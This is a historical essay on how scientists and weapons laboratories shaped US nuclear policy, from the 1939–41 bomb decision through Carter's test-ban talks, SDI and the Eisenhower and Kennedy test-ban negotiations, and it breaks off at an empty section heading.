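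In a lecture published in 1980 and in his book *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982), Zuckerman described how a new warhead usually came about. In his account, someone in a weapons laboratory saw that it was possible, and the laboratory took the idea to the armed forces, who found a purpose for it. Their staff then wrote a formal military requirement, typically citing something the enemy had or might soon have. Ministers funded the weapon, believing that soldiers had asked for it. Zuckerman had watched something similar happen with battlefield nuclear weapons. He told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that these weapons were already part of NATO doctrine when he began to ask whether anyone could fight a battle with them.

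In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), York argued that the United States had set the pace for most steps in the arms race, largely because it had more money and better technology. He also argued that enthusiastic technologists kept warning of frightening things the Soviets might do while offering machines to counter them.

If Zuckerman and York are right, government files can mislead historians, because the official story of a weapon begins with the military requirement for it. The neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, with less damage to buildings, may be an example. In April 1973 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, told a congressional committee that a small group at his laboratory was "working very aggressively" to get the Defense Department to consider using certain battlefield weapons. A censor removed the name of the weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists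 took them to be neutron bombs when it quoted the testimony in its June 1978 newsletter. The Federation's director, Jeremy Stone, had just visited Los Alamos and asked Agnew whether he was a proponent of the neutron bomb. Agnew replied that he had told officials the bomb was the way to do it, if that was what they wanted to do.

Stone's visit also suggested why a laboratory might behave this way. Los Alamos and Livermore competed constantly, and managers at each treated losing a contract to the other as a reason to cut staff. About 6,000 of the 20,000 people in the town of Los Alamos worked at the laboratory. Bowler and Morus (2020) mention the harsher possibility that scientists suggested new weapons to get the research money. York thought most of the promoters sincerely believed in their cause, and his argument is no weaker if they did.

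Neither man was neutral. Zuckerman campaigned for a complete test ban, and from 1979 York led the American negotiators seeking one. Both had seen the laboratories resist it. They were well placed to observe the pattern they described, but they had also lost arguments to the people involved.

### From uranium research to a bomb, 1939–41

The best-known example of scientists starting work on a weapon is the Einstein–Szilard letter of August 1939, which warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, kept the letter until he could get a proper meeting. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he met Roosevelt on 11 October, read the letter aloud and added his own comments about the danger. Roosevelt told an aide that the matter required action, and within days he set up the uranium committee under Briggs.

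The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that the letter was vital. Atomic Archive is more cautious, treating Roosevelt's approval of uranium research that October as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. The letter did produce a response, but a small one. In *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*, Blank (2023) puts the committee's early spending at $6,000 and adds that Szilard, Fermi and other émigré physicists were soon frustrated with its pace. Almost two years after Sachs's visit, the United States still had a research programme but no commitment to build a weapon.

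The change came from Britain, where in early 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. The committee concluded that a sufficiently pure lump of uranium-235 would explode even with fast neutrons, so a bomb could be light enough for an existing aircraft to carry. It estimated a critical mass of about ten kilograms and thought a weapon might be ready in roughly two years.

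Bush received a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, he had just read the U.S. National Academy of Sciences' second study of uranium and found it disappointing. The British draft described a specific weapon, with a size and a date, which the Americans had not given him. But a report could still be ignored. Briggs had locked earlier MAUD papers in his safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain that August and pressed Lawrence and others to take the work seriously.

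Conant also changed his mind. In September he told Lawrence and Arthur Compton that he had been arguing for setting the uranium project aside for the rest of the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes his next words: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

Bush did not wait for Compton to finish another review for the National Academy. On 9 October he met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, summarised the British findings for them. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but to come back for permission before going into production. Roosevelt also reserved questions of policy for himself, Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and Conant, which left most of the physicists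 on the project without a formal say in its purpose.

Compton's committee reported on 6 November. It put the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and estimated that plants to separate the uranium would cost $50–100 million. Atomic Archive notes that the Americans were less optimistic than the British but confirmed their basic conclusions. Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it with a brief handwritten approval on 19 January 1942, when the country was already at war, and authorised full-scale construction that June.

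The letter therefore mattered less than its fame suggests. It gave American physicists access to the president and started an organisation that Bush could later take over. But British scientists reached their result independently, and Bush and Conant were not convinced until they saw it. MAUD would probably still have reached Washington in 1941 without the letter, though perhaps with fewer American experiments under way. The committee that the letter created might have gone on recommending more research if MAUD had not arrived.

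By December 1941, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, large-scale work on the bomb was probably a "foregone conclusion," as the Nuclear Museum calls it, but only because Bush already had a credible study and a president who had told him to hurry. War alone could have held the bomb back. Conant's reason for shelving uranium had been that physicists should work on things that would help win the war, and radar was much more likely to do so. Timing also mattered more for this weapon than for any later one, because the bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered. Losing even half a year in 1941 might have meant there was no bomb to use on Hiroshima.

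This is strong evidence that scientists drove the weapon forward. Roosevelt had wanted since 1939 to keep Hitler from getting a bomb first, but for two years that led to very little. The army had not asked for an atomic bomb and had no way of knowing that it could have one. Germany offers a rough comparison. In June 1942 its physicists did not promise the armaments minister, Albert Speer, a bomb in time for the war, and he kept their work small. Historians still argue about what those physicists knew and wanted, but Speer wanted a winning weapon as much as Roosevelt did.

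### The laboratory directors and President Carter, 1978

Unlike Szilard, a laboratory director has an institution to protect. In June 1978 Agnew and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, met President Jimmy Carter to argue against a comprehensive test ban, which would have ended the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. A few years later, in *The View from San Diego*, Agnew told Mulkin that the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, had arranged the meeting and that he and Batzel had talked to Carter for almost two hours. He said they had "turned Carter around" with facts, so that Carter did not introduce the ban he had been planning. As proof, Agnew cited the number of enemies they had made on the other side.

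The enemies the two directors made show that people believed they had influenced Carter. Finding out whether they did requires comparing his policy before and after they met him.

Leonard (2012), in *Comprehensive Contradiction*, uses declassified papers to reconstruct Carter's test-ban policy. In his first week in office, in January 1977, Carter called for an end to all nuclear explosions. He then sought a treaty of unlimited duration with the Soviet Union and Britain, and by the end of the year the three countries had agreed on 90–95 per cent of the text. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a comprehensive ban since at least March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). By the spring of 1978, their main worry was that without occasional tests nobody could be sure ageing warheads would still work.

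Carter seems to have learned late that experts in Britain and the United States wanted a few explosions during the treaty to check their stockpiles. When the British prime minister, James Callaghan, told him this in April 1978, Carter replied that nobody had brought the question to him and that tests during the treaty would defeat its purpose, according to the paraphrase in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978).

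Carter's advisers discussed a test ban on 2 May, according to the minutes in the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, opposed a ban because of doubts about verification and because the laboratory directors thought they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without testing. The other agencies said they could accept a ban that expired after a fixed term. Defense and Energy preferred three years but could accept five. On 20 May Carter chose five years, with no tests at the kiloton level.

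Carter thus made his biggest concession, from a permanent ban to a temporary one, nearly four weeks before the directors met him. On 12 June, Schlesinger said that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, the choice between three and five years would become critical, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. An official offered to ask whether Carter wanted to reopen the matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*, an October 1978 newsletter issue that also covered the test ban, dates the directors' visit to 15 June, citing a *Washington Post* report. The directors objected to a five-year ban that allowed no nuclear explosions.

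By 11 July Carter had settled on three years. *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, the new instructions Brzezinski prepared for him, gave confidence in the stockpile as the reason, and Carter wrote "ok" at the top. The instructions also permitted experiments equivalent to less than a hundred pounds of explosive.

The timing fits the idea that Agnew and Batzel helped move Carter from five years to three. It fits equally well with pressure from Schlesinger, who had raised the subject three days before they arrived, and from the chiefs, who formally proposed three years in early July. Agnew's larger claim does not hold up. Carter kept refusing the kiloton tests the Energy Department wanted. In January 1979, the U.S. Department of State's *Options Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group* recorded that the Soviets had accepted the three-year term and discussed how to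 word the review at its end. That June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979), Carter gave Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev a handwritten list of proposals that still included a comprehensive ban, "with or without Britain".

Simpler reasons also help explain why no treaty followed. In July 1978 Carter's political advisers warned him that a Senate debate on the test ban would damage SALT II, his treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Leonard quotes Carter as deciding that the ban would not go ahead of SALT II under any circumstances. The Los Angeles Times (1985) blamed the end of the 1978 talks on a stalemate over ten detection stations in Britain. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists vigorous lobbying and doubts about ratification alongside the new concern with reliability.

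The laboratories had more influence than those two hours suggest, because Carter had been hearing their opinion from other people for months. Jones relied on it on 2 May. Michael May, a former Livermore director, told Stone that the chiefs had been ready to accept a complete ban and that the laboratory had felt obliged to tell them it would resist one. If that is accurate, the laboratories strengthened the military's opposition, which is very close to Zuckerman's account of how military requirements begin. But Stone reported the remark second hand, and the chiefs' statement of March 1977 makes it hard to say when they would have been ready to accept a ban.

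Agnew's own letters weaken the technical case. In April 1978 he wrote to Congressman Jack Kemp that, with enough money and non-nuclear testing, he expected the stockpile to last unchanged for at least ten years. He thought the most important reason for nuclear testing was to preserve the ability to design weapons. Schlesinger (1978), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*, preferred three years because it would delay the loss of design skills, and he described the penalty for safety and reliability as limited.

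Other weapons scientists disagreed with the directors. In a letter to Carter on 15 August, Garwin, Norris Bradbury (Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos) and J. Carson Mark, who had headed the laboratory's theoretical division, said that inspection and remanufacture could keep the weapons working for as long as anyone wanted. Hans Bethe endorsed the letter. It came two months after Agnew and Batzel's visit and a month after Carter had chosen three years. The critics had expertise comparable to the directors', but the directors had run the laboratories that certified the warheads, and the energy secretary had gotten them a meeting with Carter.

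### Edward Teller and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Teller, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb and opposed a test ban in the 1950s, is the scientist people most often credit with persuading a president to pursue a weapon. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) dates Reagan's interest in missile defence to 1967, when he visited Teller at Livermore as governor of California. Reagan gave the SDI speech sixteen years later, and Teller had plenty of chances to return to the subject in between.

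In 1981 Reagan raised missile defence with his science adviser, George Keyworth, a physicist who admired Teller. Keyworth set up a task force that included Teller. On 14 September 1982 Teller saw Reagan at the White House and asked for more support for the X-ray laser, a Livermore project code-named Excalibur. The laser was meant to use the energy of a nuclear bomb exploding in space to produce beams that destroyed missiles in flight. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller was pushing an exciting idea.

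Accounts differ on what the experts then told Reagan. Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, written soon after the speech, reports that the task force told him in early 1983 that the idea seemed technically feasible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes the recommendations of Keyworth's panel as lukewarm. Reagan may have noticed only the encouraging part of the advice.

A second account centres on White House staff and the military. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, the deputy national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, looked for an ally and found Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, who shared Reagan's moral dislike of relying on nuclear missiles. Watkins got the other chiefs to approve a briefing, which they gave Reagan on 11 February 1983. A White House participant writing in SpaceNews also begins the story there. Another SpaceNews article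 stresses domestic politics, since 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear arms that January and Reagan needed an answer to them. Most of the speech on 23 March argued for a larger defence budget, and missile defence came only near the end.

Teller could have influenced this process indirectly, because he had talked to Watkins over lunch in January. But Watkins disliked the idea of putting nuclear explosives in space, and the chiefs did not propose a crash programme. They wanted Reagan to consider defence more seriously, and he turned that suggestion into a promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

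Other writers trace the idea to Reagan himself. His aide Martin Anderson dated it to a 1979 visit to the air defence command centre in Colorado, where Reagan learned that the United States could track an incoming missile but not stop it. The *Los Angeles Times* (1985) reported that Reagan wrote the relevant passages himself, consulting only McFarlane and Keyworth. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that McFarlane drafted them while Keyworth looked on. Neither version includes Teller in the drafting. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Reagan avoided the usual channels because he expected the government's experts to reject the proposal.

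According to the History News Network, historians are unsure how much Teller's warnings affected Reagan. Bridger's judgement that Teller and a few colleagues persuaded him is defensible if it means they made a defence seem possible to a man with no technical training. Teller had been doing that since 1967, and Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* agrees that recent experiments with beam weapons encouraged Reagan. But the freeze movement, McFarlane and the chiefs had more to do with the timing in 1983. The form of the plan was also Reagan's, since he wanted a shield that would end the reliance on nuclear weapons, and Teller was offering one powered by nuclear bombs.

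Teller's influence is easier to see after the speech, when Livermore wanted money for the X-ray laser. In December 1983 he wrote to Keyworth that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at Livermore, thought this was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but Batzel would not let him send it. Keyworth therefore got the laboratory's most optimistic opinion without Woodruff's objections.

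### The physicists' campaign against SDI

Many more physicists opposed SDI than supported it. In 1985 academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge to refuse SDI research money. Within about a year roughly 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

The most authoritative criticism came in 1987 from the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists. Its panel, which had access to secret data, studied directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). It found that every existing candidate needed to improve a hundredfold or more in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It estimated that the country would need at least a decade of intensive research to make an informed decision.

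SDI carried on, partly because Reagan had set the policy before he asked scientists to carry it out. He kept the sceptics out of the decision in 1983, then used his speech to ask the scientific community to find a way to make nuclear weapons useless. By 1987 SDI had its own office in the Pentagon, contractors across the country and a budget of more than $3 billion a year.

The Society's findings were also less of a setback for supporters than they first appear. The panel called for ten more years of research, which gave supporters a reason to fund it. And because the panel had assessed beams but not rockets that would crash into missiles, officials who wanted to deploy something soon could turn to those rockets.

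Some supporters did not need the shield to work, because they valued SDI as a bargaining chip or expected it to force the Soviet Union into an expensive race. Reagan believed in SDI enough to give up a sweeping arms agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986 rather than confine the research to laboratories. Physicists could show that a leakproof shield was a long way off, but that did not address the other reasons for wanting SDI.

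The campaign may have limited the programme, since every year Congress voted less money than Reagan requested. Budget deficits and doubts about the ABM Treaty also encouraged cuts, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction the physicists caused.

### Proposals that officials turned down

Advocates may look powerful only because they offered what officials already wanted. A president who wants a missile shield will find a physicist who believes in one, and the physicist will then seem to have persuaded him. Such a scientist is still ratifying a decision, though enthusiastically. This objection applies well to Teller in 1983 but poorly to the MAUD Committee. In 1978 it applies to Schlesinger and the chiefs, who already agreed with Agnew, but not to Carter, who disagreed. Carter compromised on the length of the test ban but refused to give it up.

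It is also hard to separate officials' own views from those they had learned from the laboratories. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had once directed Livermore. Donald Kerr, who argued for testing on behalf of the Energy Department in 1978, succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos the next year. When such men agreed with the laboratories, a historian could describe this either as officials deciding for themselves or as laboratory scientists gaining government office.

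Failed proposals are a better test of scientists' influence, but accounts of the arms race tend to neglect them. Teller and Livermore spent years promoting nuclear explosions as a way to dig harbours and canals. The United States had halted that programme by the mid-1970s, for environmental reasons according to Leonard. A historian who looks only at weapons the country built will overestimate scientists' influence, because this leaves out the proposals that failed.

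Some proposals succeeded against opposition. Agnew told Mulkin that he had helped persuade Kennedy to fit warheads with electronic locks, so that anyone who seized a warhead could not set it off. He said the armed forces fought the idea because they saw it as an insult to their integrity. In 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. Here too, the main witness is the man claiming the credit, but the military's resistance makes it harder to argue that he was giving officials what they had asked for. However, Kennedy was already worried about losing control of those weapons.

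Carter and Reagan made different decisions about the neutron bomb on much the same technical case. Agnew's laboratory had promoted the weapon since at least 1973. Carter postponed its production in April 1978, two months before his meeting with Agnew, and Reagan ordered production in August 1981.

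## The view that advice worked when a president wanted it

Carter and Reagan heard much the same technical case for the neutron bomb and made opposite decisions. This fits the view of several historians that scientists changed nuclear policy when a president was already looking for an alternative to what the military and the weapons laboratories offered him, and had scientists close enough to him to work one out.

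Bundy stated this view most generally in a 1982 New York Review of Books essay on Truman and the hydrogen bomb, where he concluded that the study behind a nuclear decision rarely goes deeper than the president demands. He observed that officials on interagency staffs kept to their own agencies' business, so an idea that involved both physics and diplomacy went unstudied unless the president asked for a study. Bundy wrote that when serious scientists held three views, the president should understand all three. He expected most examples of presidents doing this to come from the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations.

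Other historians reach similar conclusions. Herken describes presidents who at different times accepted, resisted and ignored scientists' advice. Wang stresses that PSAC's members were as ready to tell a president what technology could not do as what it could, which suited Eisenhower. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, argues that Eisenhower strongly wanted an agreement to stop nuclear testing, which many recent scholars had doubted. Bridger gives Wiesner much of the credit for the 1963 test-ban treaty, which Kennedy also wanted.

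This argument can become circular. If historians infer what a president wanted from what he did, any advice he followed will count as advice he wanted. The test ban is a better case than most because Eisenhower had said what he wanted years before he had scientists to help him get it. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford 2003), quotes him telling the National Security Council in May 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. He complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

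### The "clean" bomb

Eisenhower took no decisive step for the next three years. Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, fervently supported testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose him. According to Snead (2008), in *Review of Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, Greene found that Strauss controlled the scientific information Eisenhower received before 1957 and kept almost all dissenting opinions from him. Greene (2015) later argued in *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite* that a small group monopolised the technical conclusions and held Eisenhower back for the first half of his presidency.

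In June 1957 Strauss took three Livermore physicists to the White House: Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division. According to Time's *The Clean Bomb*, they had 45 minutes with Eisenhower. They told him that Livermore was learning to make "clean" hydrogen bombs, with far less radioactive fallout. The work required more tests, so the scientists could present testing as the humane choice. Eisenhower repeated the claim to reporters that week. The notes for a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) three weeks later record Khrushchev calling it "a stupid thing to discuss clean atomic weapons".

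The visit's effect is hard to judge. Harold Stassen, who handled disarmament for Eisenhower, had suggested accepting an early halt to testing, and the administration rejected this. Strauss and the Pentagon would have opposed Stassen anyway. But Rabi believed that Lawrence and Teller had made a difference, and in October he told Eisenhower in person that accepting their views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower answered that he had seen them because the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked him to, and that he thought them eminent in their field.

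Greene's account of a president trapped by his advisers leaves out part of Eisenhower's own responsibility. Nobody forced him to rely on Strauss or prevented him from sending for Rabi earlier. A 1989 review of *Danger and Survival* in The New York Review of Books reports Bundy's complaint that Eisenhower, an honest man who depended on some awful subordinates, worried about the effects of nuclear war but did too little about a test ban. Greene also criticises him for failing to lead decisively. On this evidence, Eisenhower wanted a ban, but not enough to seek out scientists who would tell him how to get one until Sputnik prompted him to.

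### Killian and the president's new committee

Three and a half weeks after the satellite went up, Rabi presented the findings of an existing science advisory committee to Eisenhower. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows that he argued for a halt to nuclear testing on military grounds. The Soviet Union would soon have long-range missiles, and the committee believed that their warheads shared a weakness of early American ones. Exploding a 100-kiloton weapon within several miles of an incoming warhead, at more than 100,000 feet, would set the warhead off too early and with little force. If the Soviets kept testing, they would find and correct the flaw. Rabi thought it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the last Soviet series.

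Eisenhower said he had often favoured freezing an American lead, but that stopping tests now would be a complete reversal, hard to explain to the public and to NATO. He asked Rabi whether the rival groups of scientists respected one another. Rabi replied that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Eisenhower then told the scientists to meet, resolve their differences if they could, and find out whether a country could test in secret. Rabi assured him that the committee was only recommending that someone study a halt.

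Within weeks Eisenhower created PSAC and made Killian his science adviser. Hans Bethe, a PSAC member, led a working group on the question Eisenhower had raised, and it reported in March 1958. Burr and Montford describe the report as part of the science advisers' effort to talk the president into a ban. The group expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve that lead. It thought monitoring stations, ground inspections and overflights could make serious cheating too risky, except with small explosions. It admitted underground tests would be hard to detect.

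Killian and Bethe, whose standing matched that of Lawrence and Teller, gave Eisenhower an answer to the AEC's technical objections, but they had less to do with the timing. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Washington under heavy pressure to respond. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was already worried that testing would cost the country its allies. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* includes a draft announcement from that year, never issued, in which Eisenhower would have promised no tests for two years after the summer series in the Pacific. In June, before the technical talks began, Dulles told Strauss that he wanted to stay free to accept a suspension later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958).

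### Geneva and the moratorium

Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to let scientists from both blocs study how to monitor a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer, with James Fisk of Bell Laboratories leading the Americans. The delegates considered air samples, sound waves, radio signals and seismic waves. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

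On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He had made up his mind slightly before they finished. On 20 August Strauss, by then out of office, went to see him to protest against the decision, and Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position offered nothing except an endless arms race. Killian had been arguing for taking the chance since at least 13 August, when he said that the Geneva scientists had achieved the most serious discussion of disarmament controls so far.

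All three countries rushed through a last round of tests that autumn. The moratorium that followed lasted nearly three years, until September 1961. Dulles might have obtained a shorter pause on diplomatic grounds alone. But without the Geneva report, Eisenhower would have had to overrule the AEC and the Pentagon with no answer to their claim that the Soviets could cheat. The moratorium is the best evidence that PSAC and its allies influenced a decision, because they enabled Eisenhower to do what he had wanted to do for four years.

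### Earthquakes and hidden explosions

A seismometer can record an underground explosion from thousands of miles away, but it is difficult to tell the explosion from an earthquake. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. If the signal is weak, background vibration hides this first movement. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so inspectors would have many more doubtful events to visit under a treaty that covers smaller explosions.

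The Geneva experts had data from very few underground explosions. In October 1958 the United States fired several more in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from the new data that explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and that many more earthquakes were equivalent to a small explosion. PSAC made the findings public in January 1959, although they damaged the case for the treaty it favoured. Dulles expected the Soviets to see the release as a breach of faith, and their negotiators refused to reopen the technical questions.

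Teller felt vindicated. In the *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958), Strauss noted that Teller visited him in December and reminded him of a July warning that the American delegates misjudged how well they could detect underground tests. But the Air Force had made its own mistake by greatly overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figure, and some Air Force scientists also doubted it. Because the work was so highly classified, it took several years for a reassessment to expose the error.

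Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised the second technical problem when he proposed setting off a bomb inside an enormous underground cavity, a technique physicists called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, so the wave that reaches distant instruments is much weaker.

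Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist and PSAC member, reviewed the idea for senior officials in July 1959. He estimated that hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 125 metres across, and would cost $2–4 million. He doubted anyone would do it but said the theory had survived severe scrutiny. John McCloy, who was advising the State Department on disarmament, thought the problems of digging such a hole were almost insurmountable. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, wrote in December that hiding a test in a large hole was much easier than people had supposed, and that inspectors had very little chance of finding one.

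*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which draws on interviews with most of the American scientists involved, gives figures that support McCloy. American engineers later planned a cavity to muffle an explosion of 100 tons, a hundredth of the size Bacher had considered. They expected it to cost $3.2 million and take almost a year. By the middle of 1964 the programme had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, and by September 1965 nobody had tested decoupling with a nuclear explosion. Macmillan blamed the failure to get a treaty in 1960 on the American "big hole" obsession, which he thought led Washington to demand far too many inspections.

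### Kistiakowsky's briefing

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the wartime bomb, succeeded Killian in 1959. On 23 July he briefed Eisenhower on Bacher's review. Using the mistaken earthquake figures, he said that unless the United States inspected about 1,715 events in the Soviet Union every year, it would have a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. A cavity might also weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton explosion would look like half a kiloton. (By Bacher's proportions, that would need a cavity of ten million cubic metres.) Eisenhower concluded that it appeared impossible to control underground tests.

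Kistiakowsky moved Eisenhower away from a complete ban that day, and may have changed his mind more than any other science adviser did during the negotiations. Over the following months Eisenhower began to favour a limited agreement combined with joint research on detection. Both men wanted a treaty, and Eisenhower trusted Kistiakowsky, but Eisenhower retreated because of an incorrect figure. Snead, following Greene, blames the lack of scientific consensus for Eisenhower's failure to form a coherent negotiating strategy. Secrecy around the earthquake data made consensus harder to reach, since most seismologists could not check the data.

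In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones that registered below magnitude 4.75, roughly 20 kilotons by the estimates of the time. The Soviets accepted on condition that both sides also stopped the smaller tests while their scientists did the research. The AEC and the Defense Department objected that nobody could verify this. Kistiakowsky told other officials that three years of research could bring major progress but that he could not guarantee it. Later in March he assured Eisenhower and Macmillan that with a reasonable number of inspections anyone who cheated would run a real risk of being caught. Eisenhower overruled the AEC and the Defense Department and accepted a one-year moratorium on the smaller tests, leaving his successor to decide whether to continue it.

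Eisenhower and Khrushchev were supposed to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. PSAC's members had helped bring the two governments close to an agreement, but they could not prevent the collapse.

Research continued as Project Vela, which received more than $50 million in its first two budget years. An experimental station at Fort Sill in Oklahoma could soon detect events of about one kiloton from over 2,000 miles away, although scientists could not identify them until they were closer to five kilotons. An underground explosion called Gnome, in New Mexico in December 1961, showed how confusing the evidence could be. Stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan detected it, and newspapers treated this as good news for a ban. But American scientists working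 from the signals alone estimated its depth at 80 miles, when it was actually 1,200 feet, and would have called it an earthquake if they had not known about the test.

### Wiesner and Kennedy

Kennedy took office in 1961 with little enthusiasm for nuclear testing. His science adviser was Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT. The Joint Chiefs pressed Kennedy to resume testing, and that summer Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, led a panel on whether the country needed to do so. The panel found no urgent need but could not say whether the Soviets were testing secretly, and it concluded that the decision would have to be made on political and military grounds. Khrushchev settled the question by resuming Soviet tests on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis. Kennedy ordered underground tests that month and then had to decide whether to test in the atmosphere as well.

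Wiesner opposed atmospheric tests, as did the State Department and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. Kennedy agreed with much of their case. He worried about fallout and thought new tests would bring only marginal military gains. Even Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had asked for the tests, suggested over lunch that they were not really necessary. Kennedy approved the tests anyway on 2 March 1962.

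According to Jacobson and Stein, William Foster, the director of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the argument that persuaded Kennedy. Foster feared that a second unanswered Soviet test series might give Moscow an important advantage, and that the Senate would then be unlikely to approve any treaty. Kennedy did restrict the tests to those that the laboratories could not carry out underground, and insisted on keeping fallout low.

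Kennedy's decision to resume testing fits poorly with the simplest form of the view, because he wanted to avoid the tests and his science adviser gave him reasons to avoid them. He also had to consider the Senate, which supports May's complaint that Bundy neglected Congress. The British government also agreed to resume testing, though Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds great reluctance and no strong lobbying from the military or atomic scientists. Many people inside both governments would have preferred not to test.

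Wiesner had more influence on the terms of the American offer. He and Arthur Dean, the chief negotiator, had long urged Kennedy to drop the 4.75 threshold. They expected endless quarrels over whether an event had exceeded it, and thought the Soviets could cheat freely below it because the treaty allowed no inspections there. The British agreed. In March 1962 the United States dropped the threshold and proposed a ban on tests of every size. The Soviets rejected the proposal immediately because it still required inspections.

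### How the treaty came to leave out underground tests

*Comprehensive Test Ban*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the talks, gives one main reason the governments could not agree on a complete ban in 1963. The Americans believed they could not identify a significant number of underground events from seismic signals alone, and so needed to inspect some each year. The Soviets said each country's own instruments were enough. Burr and Montford's documents show how the offers changed.

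| Period | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 and early 1963 | 8 to 10, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above the threshold. If officials overestimated the number of earthquakes, this rule would make them ask for too many inspections. The uncertainty therefore widened the gap between the two sides and gave the treaty's opponents a respectable argument that didn't require them to support the arms race.

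Both governments accepted that they could monitor the atmosphere, the oceans and space without entering each other's territory, so a treaty limited to those places avoided the quarrel. The idea came from John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, rather than from the scientists who had campaigned for a complete ban. McCone, a businessman who wanted to keep testing underground, proposed it in January 1959. Dulles rejected it as politically impossible, but Eisenhower offered Khrushchev something similar that April, and Kennedy revived the offer in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused until the late spring of 1963.

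Better seismology might not have produced a complete test ban. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could maintain its superiority only by testing energetically in every environment, an objection unrelated to detection. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. More accurate seismic figures in 1959 would have strengthened Eisenhower's position and might have brought the two sides closer before the U-2 crisis, but they would not have removed either obstacle.

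### Fallout, Cuba and Khrushchev's reasons

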